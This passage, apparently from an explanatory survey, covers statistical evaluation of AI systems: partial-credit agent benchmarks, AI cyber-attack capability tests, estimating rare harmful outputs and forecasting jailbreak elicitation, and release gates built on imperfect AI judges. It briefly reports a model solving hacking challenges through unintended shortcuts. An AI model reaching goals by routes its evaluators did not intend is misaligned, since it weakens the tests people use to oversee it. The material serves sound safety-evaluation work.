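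*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, averages 27 checkpoints per task. It applies them to the computer's final state, in no fixed order, so different valid solutions can earn full marks. Its designers also looked for correct solutions that the checkpoints would wrongly reject. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a checkpoint can accept any of several equivalent tools. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses "make-good" credit, under which a correct final result earns the points for earlier checkpoints that the agent appeared to miss.

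Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, instead chose ten hacking challenges with a single solution path each. They derived the checkpoints from published solutions, but acknowledge that a published solution may describe only one of several routes, and each route would then need its own checkpoints. An AI judge decides which checkpoints a run has passed, so the judge's errors also affect the score. With the best pair of models for summarising and judging the runs, agreement with human graders was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With one summarising model, agreement was worse than chance.

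Reading partial credit as a success rate overstates how often an agent completes tasks. The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 tests, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. An average over checkpoints can be high even when complete success is rare. For example, an agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 44% of the time.

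*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). With so few attempts, the complete runs alone can't establish that the newer version is better, since the 95% intervals overlap, at about 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one.

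Google DeepMind, where the milestone method originated, now counts complete solutions in its cybersecurity tests. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. A strict milestone rule might have marked those two as failures. Experts reviewed the runs, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved out of caution.

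The same tests count a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds, so the result depends on the number of attempts, as a best-of-50 attack success rate does. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer and more realistic challenges from start to finish. This would be much stronger evidence that the model can't solve them if it had made 200 attempts at each rather than ten.

Real attackers can also make many attempts, and they may not have to start over after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what the ten failures at each of four milestones would imply for a longer campaign, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. They assume that the agent has no alternative route and that its chance of passing a milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can conclude with 97.5%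 confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they can conclude this for only ten attempts.

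## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in a million requests would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion requests daily. Yet an evaluator who tests 65,536 random inputs has a 94% chance of never seeing it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that it takes about 1/μ ordinary runs to observe an event with probability μ once.

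Milestones can help with estimates for an agent's long tasks, but a single bad output may have no milestones to measure. Researchers instead choose inputs that make the failure more likely, which can give an unbiased estimate that is still zero almost every time. Alternatively, they extrapolate from the model's internal activations, which usually gives a positive estimate with an unknown bias.

### A test with known answers

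In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared the two approaches on a problem small enough to check. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. In this study, each model always outputs the token with the highest logit.

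The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The quantity to estimate is the probability that a random input makes the model output a particular target token. The target tokens are harmless, and outputting one stands in for a rare failure.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 2^16 (65,536) model calls.

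### Why importance sampling returns zero

Højmark and colleagues used importance sampling to explain the flaw in expert best-of-N. It can also help estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Evaluators sample inputs from a distribution that makes the failure common, then reweight the results to correct for the change.

Suppose a model fails only when the input contains a particular word. The word appears in one input in 100,000, and the model fails on 10% of those inputs, so the true failure rate is one in a million. An evaluator samples 1,000 inputs from an altered distribution in which half contain the word, and about 50 produce failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. The estimate's standard deviation is about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 50 million inputs for the same precision.

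Suppose a second word is just as rare and just as harmful, but the evaluator doesn't know about it, so the true rate is two in a million. In about 1,999 evaluations out of 2,000, no failure from the second word appears, and the estimate stays near one in a million, half the true rate. In the other evaluation, one such failure appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about one in 500, a thousand times too high. The estimator is still unbiased. If the evaluator hadn't known about the first word either, almost every estimate would be zero.

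Wu and Hilton tried two automatic ways of finding inputs that produce a rare target token. The first samples an input token more often the more it raises the target's logit on average, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. For the rarest targets, both methods often found no input that produced the token and so returned an estimate of zero. Clipping estimates to the range of possible probabilities doesn't correct this, because zero is within that range.

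The best altered distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it requires knowing where the failures are. A good approximation can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This is a different and easier quantity to estimate, because only the answer varies for a fixed prompt, and the probabilities they could check were around one in 10,000 or higher.

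### Combining activations as if they were independent

Wu and Hilton's other main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. QLD runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each set of activations into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token. QLD uses a sorting shortcut to calculate this share without checking the pairs one by one.

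Pairing the parts this way assumes that they are independent. The method rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 1,000. Under independence, both are extreme for one input in a million. If they are really extreme together for only one input in 100 million, the estimate is 100 times too high. The correlation between the two events is only −0.001, so the rescaling would do little to correct the error.

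More data can't remove this error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of importance sampling.

### How the methods scored in 2024

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing estimates of such small numbers. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million is 1,000 times too high, but its squared error is only about 10^−12. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate θ to the estimate T:

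loss = θ/T − ln(θ/T) − 1

For a true rate of one in a million, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4. The loss therefore penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

To score the many estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton first replaced each method's estimate T with aT^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number. The table gives the average loss after this step.

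| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, and its random-walk version did better than the other version on the two larger ones. Even so, the random walk's loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model is slightly more than an estimate ten times too high would get.

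The comparison makes importance sampling look better than it would in practice, because a real evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities and so couldn't replace the zeros this way. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods based on activations, since some failures may be practically impossible to find by search. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

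### Multilevel splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on the same models and input distributions. It adapts multilevel splitting, a relative of the subset simulation that engineers use for floods:

1. Take 2,000 sets of activations from random inputs. Score each by subtracting the highest other logit from the target's logit, so that the model outputs the target when the score is above zero.
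2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the scores reach. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move every copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold each time until the threshold reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived.

Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds. A threshold cannot be skipped, just as a flood cannot reach a high level without passing the lower ones. An agent, however, can skip milestones.

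The random steps have to follow the distribution of real activations, which is unknown. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more common. Ideally, the method would give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under this approximation, but that estimate can still be wrong for the real model. Some of the activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible input.

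The choice of distribution can greatly affect the estimates. In a test of 12 tokens on the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when using a normal distribution. With the t-distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose, 8% were that far off. Their version still partly has QLD's problem because it treats the dimensions of the rescaled activations as independent. A version that let the dimensions become extreme together had no errors that large in the same test.

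### A loss that can score zeros

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the Itakura–Saito loss, so that they could score every estimate without transforming it first. With ε as a tiny positive number, their loss is

loss = θ^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − θ) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = θ to t = T

The first factor in the integral grows with the distance from the truth. The second is largest near zero, so a higher α penalizes underestimates more. The ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front of the integral keeps the loss for an error of a given ratio about the same whatever the true rate is. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting it to 1.5 gives 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), where r is T/θ, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have the same loss.

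The next table shows the loss for a true rate of one in a million. Every row uses ε = 0 except the last, which uses the small values from the experiments.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| Zero | about 1,070 | about 3 million |

### The ranking reverses

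The averages over the eight input distributions depend strongly on α.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
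| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting clearly outperformed QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Splitting had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. When the loss penalized underestimates more, QLD had the lower loss in all 24.

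QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates. At α = 2, a few severe underestimates can outweigh many moderate overestimates.

Importance sampling, which did best in 2024, now comes last. The new loss heavily penalizes its estimates of zero, and these were not replaced using the true probabilities. The exact size of its loss means little because it depends on the choice of ε, but the main comparisons between splitting and QLD hardly changed when Parulekar and Liu varied ε by a factor of 10,000. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results.

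Neither of the two leading methods, QLD and splitting, is accurate. For Python code ending in a colon, on the one-layer model, QLD's average loss at α = 1.5 is the same as that of an estimate about 960 times too high. The average loss for splitting is the same as that of an estimate wrong by a factor of 24.

Repeating the runs wouldn't help much. When Parulekar and Liu ran the methods five times on each of 264 targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. Splitting is therefore biased for most individual tokens, upwards for some and downwards for others. It is less biased than QLD only because its errors come closer to cancelling across tokens, which is little help to an evaluator who cares about one particular failure.

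Splitting's advantage is limited to the rarer events. For tokens with probabilities above about one in two million, QLD had the lower loss at α = 1.5 on the two-layer and four-layer models. For the rarest tokens, the "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain, because a probability of one in a billion produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, so its standard error is almost half its value. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and nobody has shown that either method works on modern models or natural prompts.

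### Why an honest estimate still scores best

Under a proper scoring rule, an evaluator has the lowest expected loss when they report their honest expectation. This removes the incentive to exaggerate that they might otherwise have when overestimates are penalized only lightly.

Suppose an evaluator thinks that a failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. The average of the two is 5.05 in a million. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the expected loss from reporting T is

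(average of θ)/T + ln T + a constant

The slope of the expected loss is zero only when T equals the average of θ, which is 5.05 in a million. Any higher or lower figure has a larger expected loss, so the evaluator should report the average. The extra penalty for underestimates affects how large the loss from a mistake is, but the best report is still the average.

A biased method can still win because estimation methods don't automatically report expected values. Suppose method A is always 100 times too high, while method B is ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half. If the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally (α = 1.5), B wins with an average loss of 3.0, compared with 16.2 for A. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, A wins with 3.6, compared with 4.05 for B. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal.

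However, an evaluator who knew these error patterns could do better than either method. Dividing A's estimates by 100 would reduce its loss to zero. For B, suppose the evaluator knows only that the true rate is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it. The expected rate is then 5.05 times the estimate, and multiplying B's estimates by 5.05 cuts its Itakura–Saito loss from 4.05 to 1.6. Although this upward correction lowers the loss, it is also honest, because the average rate determines how many failures to expect in deployment, and when a rate is uncertain by orders of magnitude, the higher possibilities dominate that average.

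Penalizing tenfold errors equally in both directions can reward evaluators for understating the expected number of failures. Parulekar and Liu point out that the factor θ^(α − 2) doesn't depend on the estimate, so the loss is still lowest when every estimate equals the true rate. But the factor matters when an evaluator is unsure of the true rate. At α = 1.5, it gives more weight to the lower possible rates, which reduces the best report in the example from 5.05 in a million to one in a million. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, which isn't a proper scoring rule, leads to the same lower figure.

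### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer who has tested only 1,000 requests may want to know whether any of the next 100,000 will produce a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if the query never produces a harmful answer in testing, because the model's internal probabilities show how likely it was to give a particular answer.

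The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It assumes that, among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries in deployment.

On the original scale, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a highest elicitation probability of about 10^−8 for 100 queries and 10^−6 for 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and does so again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for 100,000.

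The method also forecasts the combined risk across many queries, because small probabilities can add up. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer together have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words.

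The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Jones and colleagues describe both methods as biased because neither is too low exactly half the time, although being too low half the time is different from being right on average.

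Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that came closer to what a developer needs to know. They sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the highest elicitation probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment gave errors of about a factor of three. Sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute, but importance sampling of the kind Angell and colleagues use could estimate these probabilities with less.

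The critical assumption is that the line is straight. Jones and colleagues justify it with extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line, and they expect it to apply by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training. This argument is suggestive but not a proof, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the line would bend if, for example, the scores followed a normal distribution or had a fixed maximum.

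The test queries must also include the most dangerous kinds of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that almost always works. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 5% chance of including it, while a deployment of 100,000 will probably include about five. In most tests, none of the ten highest scores would come from the trick, so the forecast could be far too low even if the line fitted those scores perfectly.

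Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude instead of three. Real attackers would also change their queries in response to the model. As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive.

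## Deciding whether a failure rate is low enough for release

Evaluators often estimate a failure rate to inform decisions about releasing a model. A release gate is a rule for making that decision, such as permitting release only if the failure rate is below 1%. The decision depends more on the probability that the true rate is above the limit than on the estimate itself.

### One gate and two upper bounds

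Suppose a developer applies this 1% limit to a new model. An AI judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 40 of 1,000 outputs. Youden's J is 0.75, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (4% − 5%)/0.75, or −1.3%, which clipping raises to 0.

Neither figure shows how high the true rate could be, so the developer needs an upper bound. A one-sided 95% bound, for example, falls below the true rate in only 5% of repeated evaluations. The usual approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. If the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000)/0.75, or 0.83 percentage points. The upper bound is then 0.03%, and the model passes easily.

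Suppose the developer measured the specificity on only 200 good outputs, of which the judge flagged ten. This adds 0.05 × 0.95/200 to the variance under the square root, about six times as much as the 1,000 test outputs contribute. The standard error rises to 2.2 points and the upper bound to 2.3%, so the model fails. If the measured rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 640 good outputs to bring the bound below 1%.

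The 200 human labels could be more useful without the judge. If they came from a random sample of this model's outputs and included no failures, they alone would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate.

The bound of 0.03% is much too low. Even a model that never fails would get 50 false flags on average, and would get 40 or fewer only about 8% of the time. With 39 flags, the upper bound would be −0.1%, which is impossible, and clipping it to 0 would make the model look perfect. A Feldman–Cousins interval would at least always contain a possible failure rate.

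A Bayesian calculation on the same data gives a different answer. With known error rates and a uniform prior for the failure rate, the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%, so the model fails. The probability that the true rate is above 1% is about 10%, even though a count of 40 or fewer would have a probability of only 0.8% if the true rate were 1%. This is because the Bayesian method only compares possible rates with one another, and the count is also improbable if the true rate is 0.

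The 2.3% bound can also be wrong, because it relies on a noisy measurement of the judge's specificity. If the judge had flagged 16 of the 200 good outputs by chance, the bound would have been about −1%. A judge with a true specificity of 95% flags 16 or more about 4% of the time.

A low count may also mean that the judge's specificity has changed. If the judge passes 97% of good outputs in the test set instead of 95%, the corrected estimate is 1.3% instead of −1.3%. The developer should check the specificity before treating a negative estimate as good news.

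### What can change the decision

Clipping an estimate of the failure rate, or an upper bound on the rate, to the range from 0% to 100% can't change whether it is below a release limit inside that range. If the limit is 1%, for example, a negative estimate becomes 0%, which is still below the limit, and an estimate above 100% becomes 100%, which is still above it.

Clipping negative estimates to zero can affect the release decision if the developer does it before averaging. Suppose four equally common types of request have estimated failure rates of −2%, −1%, 2% and 3%. The average is 0.5%, which passes, but clipping first raises it to 1.25%.

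Shrinkage can change the decision in either direction. Suppose a model's estimated failure rate is 1.5%, with a standard error of 1 point, and earlier models' true rates averaged 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The posterior mean, which gives the new estimate a weight of 0.2, is 0.7%, so the model passes. If the new estimate were 0.5% and the earlier models averaged 2%, the posterior mean would be 1.7%, and the model would fail. Shrinkage toward a low average reduces the estimate most when the model is exceptionally failure-prone.

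The safety margin usually matters more than either adjustment. Without a margin, a gate that compares an unbiased estimate with the limit passes a model exactly at the limit about half the time. If specificity is measured on 200 outputs, the gate would pass a model with a true failure rate of 2% about a third of the time.

### Testing the limit with an imperfect judge

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the margin into a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's verdicts are strong enough evidence against this. It is designed to certify at most 5% of models whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

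It first converts the limit, L, into a rate of flags. With f for the judge's false positive rate, a model exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of

c = f + J × L

In the example, c is 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 5.75%. The test then subtracts a margin:

cut-off = c − 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/N + L² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]

Here N is the number of outputs that only the judge has marked, s is the judge's sensitivity, m₁ is the number of failures in the calibration set, and m₀ is the number of good outputs in that set. The model passes if its flag rate is below the cut-off. As in the Santa Clara survey, sensitivity hardly matters at such a low rate.

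If the developer knows the error rates, the cut-off is about 4.5% of outputs flagged, so a model with 4.0% flagged passes. If the developer instead estimates specificity from 200 good outputs, the cut-off is about 3.0%, and the same model fails.

Both cut-offs are below the judge's false positive rate, so even a model that never fails passes only if the judge flags fewer of its outputs than expected. It would pass about 26% of the time if the judge's error rates were known, and about 7% of the time if specificity were measured on 200 outputs. The test protects users from unsafe models, but with this judge and this much data it also rejects most safe ones.

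More data would help, but the developer would need a lot of it. Suppose they want a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% to pass 80% of the time. If the judge's error rates were known, it would have to mark about 23,000 outputs. If the developer had to measure the judge's specificity, they would need about 21,000 human-labelled good outputs, however many outputs the judge marked. A direct test using only human labels would need about 2,000 outputs.

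Feng and colleagues derive when the judge is worth using. If the failure rate limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%, a judge that catches every failure beats human labels alone only if its false positive rate is below about 0.5%. The judge in the example has a false positive rate ten times that threshold.

The simulations used an easier setting, with a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The tests kept false certifications near or below 5%, both in the simulations and on data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. Tests based on PPI usually approved more of the safe models. No practical method did as well as a test that was given the judge's true error rates.

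The guarantee is weaker when the limit on the failure rate is low. In Feng and colleagues' theorem, the chance of a false certification is at most 5% plus terms that shrink only as the data sets grow and the calibration set includes more failures. When failures are rare, the calibration set may well contain none. They warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact binomial intervals as a future improvement.

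### Three hundred tests without a failure

A developer who can label outputs reliably may prefer the simpler rule of testing 300 random outputs and releasing the model only if none is a failure. A model with a failure rate of 1% would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 tests without a failure is just under 1%. For any large number of tests, n, without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, because exp(−3) is about 5%.

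The estimated failure rate after 300 clean tests is 0, but so is the estimate after 30, when the upper bound is about 10%.

The rule requires relatively few tests, but it is strict. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would be rejected about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 tests, or two in 628, gives the same protection and makes safe models more likely to pass.

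The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Software engineers call the distribution of tasks that users bring to a system its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) weights a model's performance on different types of task by this profile. If a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of hostile ones, and 10% of requests are hostile, its overall failure rate is 0.59%. If 25% are hostile, the rate rises to 1.3% and the model no longer meets the limit.

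Their method treats tasks as independent, which they consider reasonable when each task starts in a fresh session. The method doesn't suit agents whose later tasks depend on memory or earlier actions. Similarly, 300 paraphrases of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 separate requests.

A 1% limit may also be the wrong target. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system completes a set number of future tasks without failing. With a uniform prior on the failure rate and 300 tests without a failure, the probability that the next m tasks all succeed is 301/(301 + m). That is about 50% for the next 300 tasks and 3% for the next 10,000. The model may meet the 1% limit, but it would be unsuitable for any use where a single failure in 10,000 tasks would be catastrophic.

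### How much the prior matters

When testing finds no failures, the Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior. The next table shows the answer under four priors after 300 tests with no failures.

| Prior for the failure rate | Probability that the rate is below 1% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 95.1% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default with more weight near 0 and 1 | 98.6% | 0.64% |
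| Uniform, updated with one failure in 48 tests of an earlier model | 86.4% | 1.35% |
| 50% chance of a model that never fails, otherwise uniform | almost 100% | 0% |

The model fails under the third prior and passes under the others. The fourth prior is especially risky for a release decision because it lets a few hundred tests seem to prove that the model is perfect.

The choice of a single prior is often controversial, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors and report the resulting range of posteriors. If the upper bound on the failure rate is below 1% under every reasonable prior, the developer doesn't have to defend any one of them.

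In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited claim about the system before testing, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that claim. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied it to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

Suppose an expert is willing to say only that there is at least a 50% chance that the failure rate is 0.1% or less. The worst prior for the developer makes the good possibilities as hard as possible to confirm and the bad ones as hard as possible to rule out. It therefore puts half its probability at exactly 0.1% and the other half just above 1%. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is below 1% is at least

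0.5 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ)

After 300 tests without a failure, confidence that the failure rate is no more than 1% is 93.8%, slightly below the required 95%, but 326 such tests would be enough. If the expert will commit only to a 10% chance, the developer needs 569. If the expert makes no claim, the worst prior puts all the probability on a failure rate just above 1%, and no number of tests without a failure will help.

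The method uses a prior with two spikes, which nobody believes or needs to believe, to show how much the conclusion depends on the expert's one claim. That claim can still be wrong, so it needs support from evidence other than the tests, such as the record of similar models.

### When underestimates cost more

Underestimating a dangerous failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose each point of underestimation costs k times as much as each point of overestimation. Raising an estimate T by a tiny amount saves k units of cost if the true rate is above T and adds one unit if it is below. The best T is where these balance:

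k × P(θ > T) = P(θ < T)

The two probabilities add to 1, so P(θ < T) = k/(k + 1). The best estimate is therefore the k/(k + 1) quantile of the posterior, the value the true rate falls below with that probability. When overestimating and underestimating are equally bad (k = 1), it is the median. At k = 19 it is the 95% quantile, which is also the Bayesian upper bound.

After 300 clean tests with a uniform prior, the best estimate is 0.23% for k = 1, 0.76% for k = 9, 0.99% for k = 19 and 1.5% for k = 99. All four use the same data and the same beliefs about the model. Under the Itakura–Saito loss for rare failures, the best report was always the posterior mean, but these losses reward deliberate overstatement.

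Comparing the expected losses from releasing the model and holding it back leads to the same quantile. Suppose a wrong release is K times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe model, and let P be the probability that the failure rate is above the limit. The expected loss is K × P from releasing the model and 1 − P from holding it back, so release is better only if P is below 1/(K + 1). The conventional 95% bound therefore implies that a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. That ratio is surely too low for some harms, and a developer who uses 95% out of habit hasn't considered whether it suits the harm in question.

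A rule that passes a model when the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below a limit treats every rate above the limit as equally bad. If harm grows with the number of failures, the posterior average can matter more than any quantile. Suppose there is a 96% chance that the failure rate is 0.1% and a 4% chance that it is 50%. The 95% upper bound is 0.1%, so the model passes any limit above 0.1%, but the posterior average is about 2.1%. A developer worried about such cases could set limits on both the upper bound and the average.

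### Testing many versions

Developers often test several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that the winner's estimate is too optimistic on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because good luck in testing helps a version win.

Suppose ten versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests each on 300 separate outputs. Each version's estimate averages 1%, but the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.24%. The chance that at least one version has no failures is 40%, compared with 4.9% for a single version. An upper bound that is valid for one version chosen in advance is therefore not valid for the version with the lowest estimate of the ten.

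The developer can compensate by holding each version to a stricter standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of versions tested, so each of the ten versions gets 0.5% instead of 5%. Each version must then pass 528 tests without a failure. It takes fewer tests to choose a version using the first set of tests and then run 300 new ones on that version alone. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300, however lucky it was in the first set.

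Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage. The posterior mean is correct on average, even for a version chosen because it looked best, provided the prior is right. Otherwise, that version's estimate may still be too optimistic.

Choosing a judge causes the same problem. A developer who tries several judges on the calibration set and keeps the most accurate will tend to overestimate its accuracy. Feng and colleagues advise selecting the judge on separate data or, if that isn't possible, using a correction such as Bonferroni.

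### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

The 40 flags in the main example support several decisions, depending on the rule.

| Figure compared with the 1% limit | Value | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of flags | 4.0% | No |
| Corrected estimate | −1.3% | Yes |
| Clipped estimate | 0% | Yes |
| 95% upper bound, error rates known | 0.03% | Yes |
| Bayesian 95% upper bound, error rates known, uniform prior | 1.2% | No |
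| 95% upper bound, specificity measured on 200 outputs | 2.3% | No |

A developer under pressure to release could find a respectable argument for any rule that permits it. Even without bad faith, people tend to look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike. Choosing a rule after seeing the data is like the physicists' flip-flopping between types of interval, and it can similarly reduce coverage below the stated level.

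The developer should therefore fix the rule before testing, including the inputs, the definition of a failure, the judge, the estimator, the confidence level and the response to a negative estimate. The rule should also include when to stop testing, because a developer who keeps going until 300 outputs in a row are good will eventually get such a run. With a model that fails 1% of the time, this takes about 1,900 tests on average.

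Changing a planned analysis can be reasonable, because testing can reveal problems nobody foresaw, such as a defect in the judge. Gelman and Carpenter, for example, had good reason to tighten their prior. Evaluators can make such changes openly by publishing the original result beside the new one and explaining what changed and why. If the change turns a failure into a pass, a fresh test is safer, because the new data can't have influenced the choice of rule.

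### How AI companies state their limits

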